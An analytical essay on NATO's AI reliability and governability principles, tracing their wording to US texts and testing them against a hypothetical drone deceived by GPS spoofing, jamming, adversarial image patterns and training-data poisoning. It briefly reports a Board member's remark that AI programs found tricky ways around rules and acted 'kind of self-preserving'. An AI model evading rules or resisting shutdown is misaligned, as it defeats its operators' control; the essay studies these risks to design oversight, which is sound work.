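# Reliability and Governability in NATO's Principles of Responsible Use of AI

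## NATO's principles and the manipulation of military AI

NATO's Principles of Responsible Use are six commitments on how the alliance and its 32 member states, which NATO calls Allies, develop and use artificial intelligence in defence. Allied defence ministers endorsed them in October 2021 as part of NATO's first AI strategy, and NATO published a summary of the strategy that includes the text of all six. Two of them are relevant when an enemy deceives an AI system. Reliability concerns testing and whether a system is safe, secure and robust in its intended use. Governability concerns control, including whether people can notice that a system is going wrong and stop it.

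A strike drone might have two automatic functions. A classifier program picks out possible targets by sorting objects in the camera image into categories such as tank, lorry or car, and a satellite-navigation receiver works out the drone's position. As the drone flies over the front, an enemy transmitter spoofs the receiver, sending it false signals that it accepts as real, and the computed position drifts away from the true one. Nothing on board has failed. The receiver has a strong, well-formed signal, the classifier works as well as before, and the autopilot holds a steady course towards the wrong place. Several kilometres away, the operator notices that a road on the video does not match the road on the map, but the cause may be spoofing or an old map.

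NATO's principle of governability may require the drone to disengage as soon as anyone suspects deception, in which case an enemy with a cheap transmitter could turn drones back at will. Or it may require only that the operator can break off the mission, and leave the choice to the operator. It is also unclear what the state that bought the drone should have tested before sending it to the front.

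The six principles, in brief:

- Lawfulness: Allies develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law as applicable.
- Responsibility and accountability: people apply appropriate judgment and care, and clear human responsibility remains.
- Explainability and traceability: people can understand an application well enough for their purposes, and reviewers can examine its methods and sources.
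- Reliability: an application has a well-defined use, within which Allies or NATO test and assure its safety, security and robustness throughout its life.
- Governability: people can interact with an application, detect and avoid unintended consequences, and take steps such as disengagement.
- Bias mitigation: developers and users act to minimise unintended bias in applications and data sets.

NATO's principles of responsible use cover every type of AI application. In the summary that sets out these principles, Allies and NATO also undertake to strive to protect their AI from interference, manipulation and sabotage. That passage mentions reliability but not governability, so the published text treats manipulation primarily as something to test for and protect against.

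### The standing of a NATO policy text

NATO makes decisions without voting. By its own account, member states consult until they reach a decision acceptable to all, at every level from the North Atlantic Council, the highest political body, to the subordinate committees. An agreed text therefore expresses the will of every Ally in words that even the most reluctant government could accept. That may be one reason "appropriate" or "appropriately" appears in three of the six principles, though the phrase about appropriate judgment and care also appears in the principles that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020.

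NATO's principles are a political commitment. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, compared them with three national sets and three other multilateral texts, and classed all of them as guidance without legal force. An Ally that disregarded governability would break a commitment to the other Allies but would not, on that ground alone, violate international law. This reading is consistent with the 2021 summary, under which the principles leave existing national and international obligations unchanged and serve as "a baseline for Allies", some of which already had their own principles.

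Some of those existing obligations apply directly to the drone. Liivoja argues that several of the principles have substantial legal content and could help in interpreting the law. He points to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to take all feasible precautions to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental harm to civilians. In any state that has ratified the protocol, an operator with good reason to think that the drone has the wrong position and is about to strike would have to take that duty into account, even if NATO had no AI principles.

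Each Ally interprets such duties for itself. In NATO's Legal Gazette (2019), Steven Hill, then the alliance's legal adviser, wrote in a personal capacity that states drive the development of international law and that it is up to them to interpret their obligations. His account of detention in Afghanistan illustrates this. Individual nations, rather than NATO itself, detained people, each under its own legal obligations. Attempts to agree guidelines at headquarters level failed. The NATO-led force in the field then developed its own standard procedure, under which troops generally released detainees or handed them to the Afghan authorities within 96 hours. Hill thought this was stricter than international law required. A working rule for suspected spoofing could conceivably come from a command in the field in the same way, without any change to the principles.

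Allies also develop, buy and certify almost all of the alliance's weapons themselves. NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption*, updated in July 2026, presents even the alliance's plan for faster adoption of new technology as a way to help Allies speed up their national processes. NATO's technical standards leave room for national choice too. NATO has hundreds of standardization agreements, or STANAGs, in which member states agree to implement a standard, on matters from air-to-air refuelling to ammunition. According to the Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization in NATO*, states may agree to introduce such a standard in whole or in part, with or without reservations. A standardization recommendation is weaker and does not commit states to implement anything.

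NATO has more control over the NATO Enterprise, meaning its own staffs, commands and agencies, than over its Allies. When it established its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in 2022 to put the principles into practice, it decided that the Enterprise would comply with the board's certification standard once it was issued, while Allies could use the board's tools voluntarily. A national army can therefore choose whether to apply those tools to its drones.

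NATO has published only summaries of its 2021 AI strategy and the 2024 revision. On the day the revision came out, Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that the alliance had not released the full document and that the official summary contained few details. That summary lists the six principles again but does not restate what they require. Neither summary contains a rule on suspected deception, though the unreleased documents may.

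### How an enemy deceives a system without breaking into it

Adversary manipulation is any deliberate act by an opponent to make an AI system err, whether through its training data, inputs, model or links. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an article for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, Alhajjar (2022) explains that machine-learning techniques are vulnerable to manipulation because engineers did not originally design them to compete with intelligent opponents. He adds that armies find robots most attractive in contested territory because it is the most dangerous place for soldiers, but the enemy also has the most control there over what the robots encounter.

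Spoofing feeds false satellite signals to the drone's receiver. The receiver computes its position from differences in the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Those signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them. The format of the open civilian signals is public, so anyone with the equipment can imitate them. Encrypted military signals are much harder to forge, although an attacker can sometimes record and rebroadcast them. If false signals shift the drone's computed position by two kilometres, it will search for lorries around a village instead of a supply depot, and it may well find some. An acceptance test with genuine signals would have given no warning, because the receiver is working as specified when it computes a position from whatever signals arrive.

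Jamming drowns out a signal with noise rather than replacing it with a false one. A jammer beside a bridge might cut off both a drone's satellite navigation and its radio link to the operator. A lost signal is usually easier to notice than a false one because the receiver can report that it has no position, but the operator may lose the means to respond at the same moment. A drone that flew perfectly on a test range without interference can still be helpless near that bridge, and jamming it requires no access to its software.

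A third method alters what the camera sees instead of altering signals. Classifiers do not always sort images by the features a person would use, and a small, calculated change can move an image into the wrong category. Alhajjar recounts how researchers made a classifier label a school bus an ostrich by changing pixels, and how a few pieces of tape could make autonomous vehicles swerve into the wrong lane or speed through a stop sign. His military equivalents are a weapon that mistakes friendly combat vehicles for enemy ones and a system that mistakes an enemy fighter jet for a bird. The attacker does not need to have seen the model, because an input that fools one model often fools another. The attacker can therefore build a substitute, find a pattern that defeats it, and paint that pattern on a real vehicle.

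Ordinary tests rarely catch an AI system's vulnerability to manipulated images, because testers measure accuracy on images that nobody has tampered with. It is hard to judge how well such attacks would work in combat, because Alhajjar's military cases are hypothetical and the demonstrations behind them come from civilian image classifiers, games and road vehicles. A painted pattern would also have to work despite dust, distance and changes in viewing angle.

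Poisoning happens earlier, while developers are training the model. Scott-Hayward (2022), in *Securing AI-based Security Systems*, gives the example of an attacker who adds malicious software labelled "benign" to a training set, so that the trained detector lets similar software through. An enemy might poison the drone's classifier without touching the army's own networks, by adding photographs of a missile launcher labelled as a civilian crane to public image collections. If the army's contractor gathers its training images there, the classifier learns to ignore the launcher. If the contractor sets aside part of the same collection for testing, the test contains the false labels too, and the classifier scores well by repeating them.

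These methods are also hard to recognise while they are in use. Scott-Hayward describes network monitors that use machine learning to spot intruders, and attackers who disguise their traffic as harmless. The monitor raises no alarm, and the intruder gains time to move further through the network. Users of a manipulated military system may likewise have no more than a vague sense that something does not fit, as with the road in the operator's video.

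### Robustness to nature and robustness to an opponent

Scott-Hayward defines robustness as reliable operation across a range of conditions, including attacks. The definition combines two properties that need different tests. A robust classifier keeps performing under natural variation, such as fog, snow, or a scratched lens, and also when an opponent is looking for an input that will make it fail.

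Testers can use sampling to estimate how reliably a system handles natural variation. If they run 3,000 independent trials under conditions representative of actual use and see no failure, they can say with about 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. A commander can plan around this figure because natural conditions such as fog do not get worse in response to a drone's earlier success.

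The same figure says little about how reliable the system will be against an enemy, because it measures how often the system fails when conditions arise by chance, and an enemy can choose those conditions. An enemy who finds one pattern that fools the classifier can paint it on every vehicle, so that a failure seen once in ten thousand random images occurs every time. Testers therefore need to know how the system performs under the worst change an enemy can actually make, and they can only estimate this by attacking the system themselves.

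Developers can harden a model through adversarial training, in which they add altered images with the correct labels to the training data so that the model learns to classify them properly. Scott-Hayward recommends this, and argues that evidence of testing against attacks should be a minimum requirement for accepting any AI-based security system. She also recognises that a model that withstands the attacks in a test may be robust only to those attacks. Public benchmarks such as RobustBench, which covers image classifiers, are meant to reduce this problem by using strong standard attacks and others that adapt to each defence, but they cannot include attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

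Alhajjar argues for keeping people "in or on the loop", approving or supervising the system's actions, because they can recognise an attack and steer the system back to proper behaviour. This is plausible when the system suddenly labels a vehicle as an ostrich, but less so when a navigation error grows by a few metres a second. The argument also assumes that a person who suspects an attack can do something useful about it.

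### Disengagement, deactivation and fallback state

NATO's governability principle gives disengagement and deactivation as examples of steps that people should be able to take, but NATO's summary defines neither term. In their plain sense, disengagement means breaking off the current task or attack while the system stays on, and deactivation means switching off the system or its AI function. A drone that disengages abandons its target but keeps flying and filming, so the operator can resume the mission if the suspicion of manipulation proves unfounded. Deactivating a ground sensor may do little harm. A drone will crash if its operator switches off everything in mid-air, so deactivation in flight more likely means turning off the classifier and steering by hand.

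Turning off the classifier would not counter the spoofing, however. The false position comes from the receiver, which is ordinary electronics, and the autopilot would keep using that position.

When the drone disengages or loses its link, it switches to its fallback state, such as holding position, returning to base or landing. How well each fallback works depends on the kind of manipulation. Under spoofing, a drone that returns to base by satellite navigation will head for wherever the false signals place the base. Holding position also fails, because the drone corrects its drift against a false reference. It can land without knowing where it is, but whoever controls the ground below may collect it. Designers can add a second means of navigation, such as motion sensors or a camera that compares terrain with a stored map, though motion sensors accumulate error over time and a camera needs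 a view of recognisable ground. If jamming has also cut the radio link, the operator cannot choose among these fallbacks, and the drone will follow the one its designers or its unit selected before take-off.

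## From the Pentagon's principles to NATO's reliability clause, 2019 to 2021

NATO's reliability principle covers questions such as whether anyone tests a drone against false satellite signals before it goes to the front. Most of the principle's wording is American. The Defense Innovation Board, a committee of academics and industry figures that advises the US Department of Defense, proposed a version in October 2019, and the department adopted a slightly different one in February 2020. NATO's defence ministers agreed on their own version on 21 October 2021.

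### Three versions of one clause

In 2018 the US Department of Defense asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose principles for AI in both combat and non-combat work. According to the Board's *AI Principles* (2019), the study lasted 15 months and drew on the views of more than 100 experts and almost 200 pages of public comments. The Board also held a table-top exercise and a classified "red team" session, in which participants look for weaknesses in a proposal. An informal working group that included officials from close partner nations helped the Board gather information, so some foreign governments probably knew about the American approach well before NATO adopted its strategy.

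The department was free to ignore the result. It kept all five of the Board's principles (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) but reworded every one of them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) contains the new wording and no explanation of the changes. NATO attributes its own principles to "Allied approaches" and work in international forums, without naming the Pentagon. The debt is plain all the same when the three reliability clauses stand side by side:

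| Element | Defense Innovation Board, October 2019 | U.S. Department of Defense, February 2020 | NATO, October 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | "explicit, well-defined domain of use" | "explicit, well-defined uses" | "explicit, well-defined use cases" |
| Qualities to test | Safety, security and robustness | Safety, security and effectiveness | Safety, security and robustness |
| Commitment | "should be tested and assured" | "will be subject to testing and assurance" | "will be subject to testing and assurance" |
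| Period | Entire life cycle | Entire life cycle | Entire life cycle |
| Certification | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "established NATO and/or national certification procedures" |

The word "robustness" dropped out of the Pentagon's 2020 principles and returned in NATO's in 2021. NATO's drafters seem to have worked from the Pentagon's sentence rather than the Board's, because NATO's sentence shares a run of a dozen words with the Pentagon's. NATO's clause also begins with "applications" and then switches to "capabilities", the Pentagon's noun. If so, someone replaced the Pentagon's "effectiveness" with the Board's "robustness". NATO has not published a reason.

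### Effectiveness and robustness

A drone that finds the right lorry on 95 of 100 test flights is effective under test conditions, but its robustness depends on how far that figure falls when someone switches on a spoofing transmitter.

In CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* (2022), Emelia Probasco of the Georgetown University research centre compared the Pentagon's principles with a draft risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft includes robustness, which the Pentagon's principles leave out. She wrote that AI systems are often brittle, and that they may work well with known inputs in controlled conditions but fail when something outside a narrow set of assumptions changes. The omission is more serious when an enemy is looking for such weaknesses.

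Her paper also suggests an innocent explanation for it. She observed that "robustness" was not a common term in the department, whose reviews of new equipment concentrate on effectiveness. The Pentagon may have replaced an unfamiliar word with a familiar one. A weapon that fails whenever the enemy interferes is not effective, so a conscientious tester could run the same trials under either word.

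"Security" appears in all three versions, and Probasco took it to include protection against adversarial attack, so the Pentagon's text covered manipulation too. But people often understand security as keeping intruders out, and an enemy can spoof a receiver without breaking into anything. A team could check the drone's passwords, encryption and suppliers and declare it secure without ever transmitting a false signal to it. That omission is harder to defend with "robustness" in the clause.

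The Defense Innovation Board explained its *AI Principles* in a long supporting document. It named adversarial images among the vulnerabilities that make reliable AI difficult, and called for tests to ensure that anomalous inputs do not drastically change a system's behaviour. It also recommended adaptive red teaming, in which testers play the enemy and change their methods as they learn. NATO has published no comparable commentary. The Board's explanation is useful evidence of what "robustness" meant when the word first appeared in these texts, but it cannot establish what NATO's 30 member governments meant by it two years later.

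### The clause in detail

NATO's clause first requires explicit and well-defined use cases. "Use case" is narrower than the Board's "domain of use", at least in ordinary engineering language. It describes a task and who performs it, while a domain covers the conditions in which a system operates, such as terrain, weather and the presence of an enemy. Allies could include those conditions in a use case, but the clause does not require them to.

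Within each use case, Allies or NATO are to test safety, security and robustness. Probasco criticised the Pentagon for putting three ideas under one heading, "reliable", because engineers have to verify each separately. Her objection also applies to NATO's clause. For the drone, safety includes what it does when jamming cuts its radio link. Security includes whether an enemy can tamper with its model or software. Robustness includes whether it still finds the right target when its inputs are false. These aims can conflict. If the designers make the drone land as soon as its position looks doubtful, it becomes safer for people near the wrong target but aborts its task much more often.

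Engineers also use "reliability" in a sense that the clause omits. The NIST draft defines it as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Probasco's CSET paper gives the example of software that recognises mobile missile carriers correctly 99.99 per cent of the time. If the rate slips to 98 per cent over the years, the software is no longer reliable in this sense, and may be mistaking some carriers for buses. A system can be highly reliable in this sense and still be easy to deceive, because the definition covers only performance under the given conditions.

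In the phrase "testing and assurance", assurance means all the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system, including trial results, design records and the history of its data. Defence engineers use the term TEVV, for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The Defense Innovation Board defined verification as assessing how well a system meets its specification, and validation as assessing whether it meets the user's operational need in the most realistic environment achievable. If the drone's specification doesn't mention spoofing, the drone can pass verification and still fail validation near the front.

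The commitment lasts for the entire life cycle, so one acceptance test is not enough, especially for software that changes after delivery. The Board warned that feeding new data to an existing model ultimately produces a new model, and that errors can accumulate if nobody validates the data and the choice of model each time. Systems that keep learning in service are even harder to verify. The Board thought engineers would have to do this while the systems run, using onboard checks, and noted that this could have substantial policy implications for systems that need a weapons review. Even a model that never changes needs new tests if the enemy finds a new way to fool it, although NATO's clause does not specify what should trigger retesting.

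NATO added the words on certification. The phrase "and/or" allows a national authority to certify a system alone. Two Allies can therefore certify similar drones against different tests, and the clause does not oblige either to accept the other's certificate. According to the Board, the United States already had bilateral arrangements on testing with eleven countries in 2019, all of which except Australia now belong to NATO.

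The reliability clause relies partly on "established" certification procedures. The word is odd because most procedures that existed in 2021, such as those for certifying aircraft as airworthy, predated machine learning and were not designed to assess it. Elsewhere in the same summary, NATO calls for new security certification requirements for AI.

### Testing inside limits that an enemy wants to break

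An army might define a drone's use case as finding military lorries in open country, by day, with satellite navigation available. Testers can cover those conditions thoroughly. If an enemy then jams the satellite signal, the drone is outside its use case and the test results no longer apply. The army has still arguably complied with the reliability clause, because it tested everything it undertook to test.

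It could instead define the use case as finding lorries while an enemy jams or spoofs satellite navigation. This is closer to what soldiers need, but the testers must then decide how strong the enemy's transmitter is, how far away it is, whether the false position jumps or drifts, and whether the radio link fails at the same time. Each choice is a guess about an enemy who will look for combinations the testers left out. The Defense Innovation Board conceded that adequate testing of systems that combine several AI components "may in fact be impossible", because they have too many possible states to test or simulate, particularly in unpredictable surroundings.

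The drone also may not detect that it has left its use case. Software can respond to fog because it is visible in the image. But a spoofed receiver reports a normal position, and a lorry with a deceptive pattern on its roof is still in open country in daylight, as the use case specifies. A list of permitted terrain, weather and targets cannot exclude an input that someone designed to look ordinary.

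The Board advised that systems in high-risk uses need to detect when they have moved outside their intended domain, and then either consult a human operator or halt. It placed this under "governable" rather than "reliable", and under the same principle it listed adversarial attack and manipulation among the failures that designers should prepare for. In the Board's scheme, then, testing reduces the chance that manipulation succeeds, and governability deals with the cases that testing missed. NATO's published passage on manipulation refers only to reliability.

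Incentives are also a problem. Suppliers have reason to propose a narrow use case because it is cheaper to test and easier to certify, but a commander who needs the drone near a jammer has reason to disregard it. NATO's clause does not specify what a certificate must contain. An honest one would list the forms of interference that the testers tried and those they did not, so that the commander at least knew which risk to accept.

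### "Minimising Interference in Allied AI"

In a short section of the 2021 summary, NATO predicts that some states and other actors will try to exploit "defects or limitations" in Allied AI, and commits Allies and NATO to strive to protect the use of AI from "interference, manipulation, or sabotage", in line with the reliability principle. This helps clarify "robustness", which on its own could refer just to problems like fog and scratched lenses. Since NATO invokes the same principle against manipulation, it is hard to defend a reading of reliability that excludes deliberate interference, and an Ally that tests a combat drone only without enemy interference has a weak claim to have followed the principle.

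It is less clear whether the passage covers every part of the drone. Spoofing exploits a limitation of the receiver, which is not AI, rather than of the classifier. But NATO undertakes to protect "the use of AI", which is broader than the AI component, and an attack that sends a working classifier to search the wrong village interferes with its use. The broader reading makes better military sense, though the summary does not settle which reading is correct.

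The wording here is weaker than in the principles. Under the reliability clause, testing "will" take place, but here Allies and NATO "must strive" to protect their AI, which commits them to an effort and not to a result. The only specific means of protection in that sentence is AI-enabled cyber defence, which could help against someone breaking into a network to alter a model but would do little against interference from a radio transmitter.

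The sentence on testing is weaker again. Allies and NATO "should develop adequate security certification requirements for AI", and the examples are threat analysis frameworks and tailored security audits for "stress-testing". NATO defines none of these terms, but their usual meanings give a plausible sequence of work:

- A threat analysis lists who might attack the drone, through which inputs or links, and with what equipment and knowledge.
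- An audit examines the particular drone against that list, including its training data, receiver, radio and fallback state.
- A stress test increases the pressure until something fails. Testers might raise the power of a false signal in steps, or make the false position drift more slowly each time until the drone no longer notices.

A stress test done this way shows where the drone fails. To turn the result into a certification requirement, someone has to decide how much failure is acceptable, for example by setting the largest position error the drone may accumulate before it warns the operator. The summary contains no such metric or threshold, sets no deadline for developing the requirements, and does not assign the task to a particular body. NATO did not give its Review Board the job of producing a certification standard until 2022.

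Some of this vagueness is defensible. The principles cover everything from translation software to weapons, and no single failure rate could suit both. The Defense Innovation Board argued that the level of assurance should depend on the mission, higher where lives are at stake and perhaps none where nobody's life, well-being or property is at risk. It offered no numbers either, and recommended that the Pentagon explore how to craft benchmarks. An enemy would also learn from published thresholds how strong a transmitter to build, so NATO has good reason to keep them out of a public summary. None of this explains the lack of a date or a responsible body, though the unpublished strategy may name both.

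The section also warns that AI can create vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and civil preparedness, and that hostile actors may use disinformation to make Allied publics distrust military AI. Allies commit to countering such disinformation in the context of the principles.

### What the principles were for

Public trust was a large part of the principles' purpose from the start. Michael McQuade, a member of the Board, said in C4ISRNET's *Will the Pentagon adopt these five AI principles* (2019) that the public and the people who would use these systems needed clarity about how the department should use AI. When the Pentagon adopted its principles, officials also gave a competitive reason. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020), Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, director of the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence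 Center, said that the nation that successfully implemented AI principles would lead in AI for many years.

NATO added interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces to work together, and presents the principles as a source of coherence between itself and the Allies for this purpose. A Dutch battery that receives a target location from a Polish drone needs to know how the Poles tested the drone against spoofing, including which attacks they tried. Common principles give the two armies shared terms for asking about this, but two Allies can use the same terms and give very different answers.

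David van Weel, then NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, explained the strategy at a webinar in December 2021. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he often met people who did not trust the military to use AI, and he hoped that publishing the plan, which he acknowledged was unusual for NATO, would help reduce that distrust. He also hoped that 30 democracies with common standards could influence industry, which was well ahead of governments in developing AI. But he warned against regulating too heavily before Allies knew that they could defend themselves within the rules. He gave the example of a swarm of AI-controlled drones attacking a city or its water supply, which he thought defenders could counter only with AI of their own.

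Complaints about generality had begun with the Pentagon's principles. Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020) described the five principles as a first step and "generalized intentions". NDTV's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using artificial intelligence in war* reported that they fell short of the restrictions arms control advocates wanted. The U.S. Department of Defense's *The DoD AI Ethical Principles* quotes Shanahan as calling writing the principles the easy part and implementing them the hard part. According to Stanley-Lockman's *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (2021), attention in Washington had moved to implementation by August 2021, two months before NATO's ministers met.

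Van Weel seemed to share the concern. "Principles are nice, but they need to be verifiable as well," he said at the webinar. His remedy was a network of test centres alongside universities, where Allies developing AI for defence could have it checked under protocols and standards that NATO was setting. According to the summary, test centres are also to develop best practices for Allies. Neither the summary nor van Weel's reported remarks specified a test that a system would have to pass.

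NATO's strategy answers the criticism that its principles are too general by presenting them as a baseline, "foundational" to more detailed best practices. That is reasonable for a first agreement among 30 governments, provided that the detail follows. However, the reliability clause sets no minimum level of testing. One Ally might fly its drone past a single weak jammer while another spends months trying to deceive its drone, and both could claim to have tested for robustness.

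## The governability clause of 2021 and suspected spoofing

Tests will miss some deceptions, and governability is the relevant principle when one succeeds at the front. NATO's published clause requires Allies to field systems that allow for a corrective step, but Allies decide when to take it, so the clause does not oblige anyone to break off a mission over suspected spoofing. There is a good argument that Allies must also provide some means of noticing a deception. The law of armed conflict adds a duty to stop, but only for attacks, and only once the mistake is plain.

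Under the clause, NATO and the Allies are to develop and use AI applications "according to their intended functions". The applications must allow appropriate interaction with people and make it possible to notice and avert "unintended consequences", and to take "steps, such as disengagement or deactivation", when systems "demonstrate unintended behaviour". The drone's satellite receiver is not AI, but the drone almost certainly falls under the clause because NATO's Autonomy Implementation Plan, a separate text, applies all six principles to AI-enabled autonomous systems.

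As with reliability, most of the wording is American:

| Element | Defense Innovation Board, October 2019 | U.S. Department of Defense, February 2020 | NATO, October 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | "designed and engineered to fulfill their intended function" | "design and engineer AI capabilities to fulfill their intended functions" | "developed and used according to their intended functions" |
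| To detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" | "unintended consequences" |
| Response | "disengagement or deactivation" | "disengage or deactivate" | "steps, such as disengagement or deactivation" |
| Who or what responds | "human or automated" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but "appropriate human-machine interaction" |
| Trigger | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" | "unintended behaviour" |

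### Whose intention counts

A spoofed drone may never demonstrate unintended behaviour in an engineer's sense, because its flight log would show no deviation from the specification.

The commander would disagree, because she meant the drone to search a supply depot and it is circling a village. If her intention is the test, the behaviour is unintended even though every component works.

Remarks by members of the Defense Innovation Board give some support to both views. In Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*, Michael McQuade described the problem as a fielded system that shows "behavior that was not the intended behavior", which is broad enough to include the drone over the village. But his colleague Danny Hillis was worried about AI programs like those he had built, which he said evolved in ways that were hard to predict, found tricky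 ways around his rules, and sometimes behaved in ways that were "kind of self-preserving". An off switch is an obvious precaution against such programs. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, likewise summarised the Board's principle as a need for fail-safes when an AI system acts unexpectedly, whereas a spoofed drone acts quite predictably given the signals it receives.

The Board's commentary listed adversarial manipulation among the failures that designers should prepare for, which favours the commander's view. But NATO never adopted that commentary, so any Ally can still take the engineer's view.

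This leads to an odd result. Suppose an enemy paints a pattern on a bus and the classifier labels it a tank. The classifier has made an error by its designers' standard, so the clause applies and there must be a way to intervene. If the enemy instead spoofs the receiver, and the drone goes to the wrong place and attacks the same bus, nothing has malfunctioned and the clause might not apply. The 30 governments are unlikely to have intended this. The difference may matter little for equipment, since an abort control works whatever the cause of the error, but it could matter a great deal in an inquiry into whether an Ally had kept its commitment.

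The verb "demonstrate" also limits when the clause applies. An operator who wonders why a road is missing from the map suspects a problem, but the drone has not yet demonstrated unintended behaviour.

### An ability, and one step among several

Even when the trigger is met, the clause requires only the ability to disengage or deactivate a system, and does not specify when operators must use it. Lieutenant General Shanahan explained the Pentagon's version in the same way in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, saying that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behaviour.

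The Defense Innovation Board did not want to make the ability to disable AI systems completely an absolute requirement. In a footnote, it pointed out that the Pentagon might already use weapons without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a higher bar for AI could constrain the department. An artillery shell can't be recalled once fired, and the same may be true of a drone in the last second of its dive. The Board also called fears of AI systems learning to disobey commands "not unreasonable", and said it chose its wording to balance these concerns. NATO's clause doesn't specify how late in an attack it must still be possible to disable a system.

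NATO loosened the American wording further with "such as". The Pentagon's clause requires an ability to disengage or deactivate, while NATO's lists these only as examples of the steps that must be possible. The operator of a spoofed drone might lock the weapon and keep flying, switch to motion sensors, steer by landmarks on the video, or send a second drone to look. Some of these steps would deal with a false position better than turning back, especially if the drone navigates home by the same false signals. On a literal reading, an Ally could comply with a drone that has no disengagement function, provided it offers some other effective step.

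### "Human or automated"

The Board's first draft did not specify who or what would disengage the system. Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019) took the draft to mean that military AI should have some ability to diagnose its own faults and deactivate whatever was causing them, which it said existing AI could not do. At the meeting where the Board approved the principles, Hillis felt strongly that the word "human" should be included, according to Milo Medin, a Google vice-president who also sat on the Board. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* reports that some members argued the first wording left too much to chance. The Board settled on "human or automated disengagement or deactivation".

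McQuade told reporters that the new wording did not specify whether a person, a simple automatic device or another AI system should control the off switch. Medin had in mind a simple device. He said conventional software with fixed if-then rules could monitor the less predictable AI, or a hardware cut-out could make certain actions physically impossible. Breaking Defense compared this to the gear on early fighter planes that stopped the machine guns from firing when a propeller blade was in the way.

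The Pentagon dropped the phrase four months later. Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020) listed the deletion among the changes that could be contentious. Shanahan attributed most of the changes to lawyers who wanted language appropriate for the department, and said the Board's "spirit and intent" had survived. Navy Times reported no specific reason for the deletion.

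NATO did not restore the phrase. Its "appropriate human-machine interaction" gives people some role, but a launch button and a map display might count as interaction. NATO's wording slightly favours human control. In the Pentagon's sentence, the AI capabilities possess the ability to disengage, whereas NATO's applications "allow for" it, which suggests that someone else has it. This evidence is weak, and the clause permits either people or the system to disengage.

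The omission does little harm while the radio link works. An Ally can fit an abort button to the operator's console, show on a test range that it works, and claim to have satisfied the clause. When an enemy jams the link, the button does nothing, and the drone stops only if it has been set up beforehand to stop by itself. The wording "human or automated" would not have guaranteed this, because an Ally could still have chosen the human option alone. But it would have made designers less likely to overlook the problem and made clear to governments that an automatic stop was acceptable.

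Boardman and McNeish, two researchers at the British defence ministry's laboratory, address this problem in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, written for a NATO research symposium and not on behalf of the ministry. They observe that an adversary may cut communications, and that the only feasible human control may then be control exercised in advance. Commanders can limit where and for how long a system operates, programme its responses to particular situations, and set criteria for aborting.

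Spoofing undermines some of those limits. If the operator programmes the drone to stay within a box around the depot, the spoofed drone will compute that it is inside the box while it circles the village. A time limit still works if the drone uses its own clock instead of the satellite signal. A rule that locks the weapon whenever the positions from the motion sensors and the satellite receiver differ by more than a set distance might also work, although an enemy could shift the false position slowly enough to stay below the threshold.

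### The case for a wider reading

On the narrow reading, an Ally only has to make some corrective step available once a system visibly misbehaves. The best argument against this reading comes from an earlier part of the same clause, which requires applications to allow for "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" and does not make this ability conditional on visible misbehaviour. A consequence is also different from a behaviour, since a strike on a village is an unintended consequence whether the receiver malfunctioned, the enemy deceived it, or the operator entered the wrong coordinates. Avoiding a consequence requires acting before it happens, so the ability has to exist before the drone makes a visible error.

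The American history supports this up to a point. The Board's phrase was "unintended harm or disruption", and *AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, used it to sum up the whole principle. In a footnote, the Board added that harm could include damage to the department's communications or to its ability to conduct operations or make decisions. An enemy who sends the drone to the wrong place causes that kind of harm even if nobody dies. The Pentagon then chose an even broader word, "consequences", and NATO kept it.

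Two other passages of the 2021 summary support the same reading. In one, Allies and NATO undertake to strive to protect the use of AI from manipulation, which is hard to do for a drone in flight if nobody can tell that an enemy is manipulating it. In the other, NATO promises "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before it deploys AI capabilities, and an assessment for a drone bound for a front full of transmitters should cover spoofing. However, that promise covers only NATO's own deployments, and the passage on manipulation refers to reliability instead of governability. Anyone who uses that passage to widen governability has to explain why ministers made that choice. The most likely explanation is that they were thinking about security before deployment, which neither excludes nor establishes a role for governability afterwards.

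NATO's addition to the American text may be more important. Both American clauses concern how engineers design a system. NATO requires that applications be "developed and used" according to their intended functions, so the commitment also covers what armies do with them. If an operator knows that the drone is in the wrong place and lets it keep hunting for targets there, it is hard to say that the drone is being used as intended. This is the closest the clause comes to a rule of conduct, but it does not create a duty to disengage, because the operator could instead correct the position and carry on to the depot.

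The wider reading is better for design. It keeps the words about consequences from being redundant, and it avoids the odd distinction between a painted bus and a spoofed receiver. But it requires little. An Ally could argue that the operator already has a map and a live video feed, and so can detect a wrong position. Whether that is enough depends on how hard the operator has to look, and the clause sets no standard for that.

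### Suspicion, confirmation and visible error

When the operator first notices that the road on the video does not match the map, the narrow reading requires nothing, because the drone has demonstrated no unintended behaviour and the map may be old. On the wider reading, the Ally should already have given her a fair chance to notice the mismatch and check it, perhaps with a warning when two navigation sources disagree. Neither reading requires her to turn back. She can hold fire and look for a church or river bend that appears on the map before deciding what to do.

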